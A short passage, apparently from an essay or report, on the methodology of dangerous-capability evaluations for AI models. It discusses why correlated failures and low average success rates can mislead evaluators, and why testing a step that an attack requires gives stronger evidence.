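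This defence depends on the failures having different causes. If all 20 tasks require a mouse and the model can't click accurately, the evaluator has found only one weakness, and the model might still complete a dangerous task that needs only typed commands. A low average can also be misleading when there are many ways to cause harm. If a model can do 1% of dangerous tasks and an attacker can choose among 100 of them, on average one will work.

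Evaluators can rely less on the correlation by testing a step that the real task requires. If an attack requires a working exploit and the model can't write one, the attack will fail regardless of which task people find harder. Zhao found that models did worse on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task, which strengthens this argument. However, the evaluator has to be sure that there is no other way to carry out the attack and that nobody will supply the missing step.
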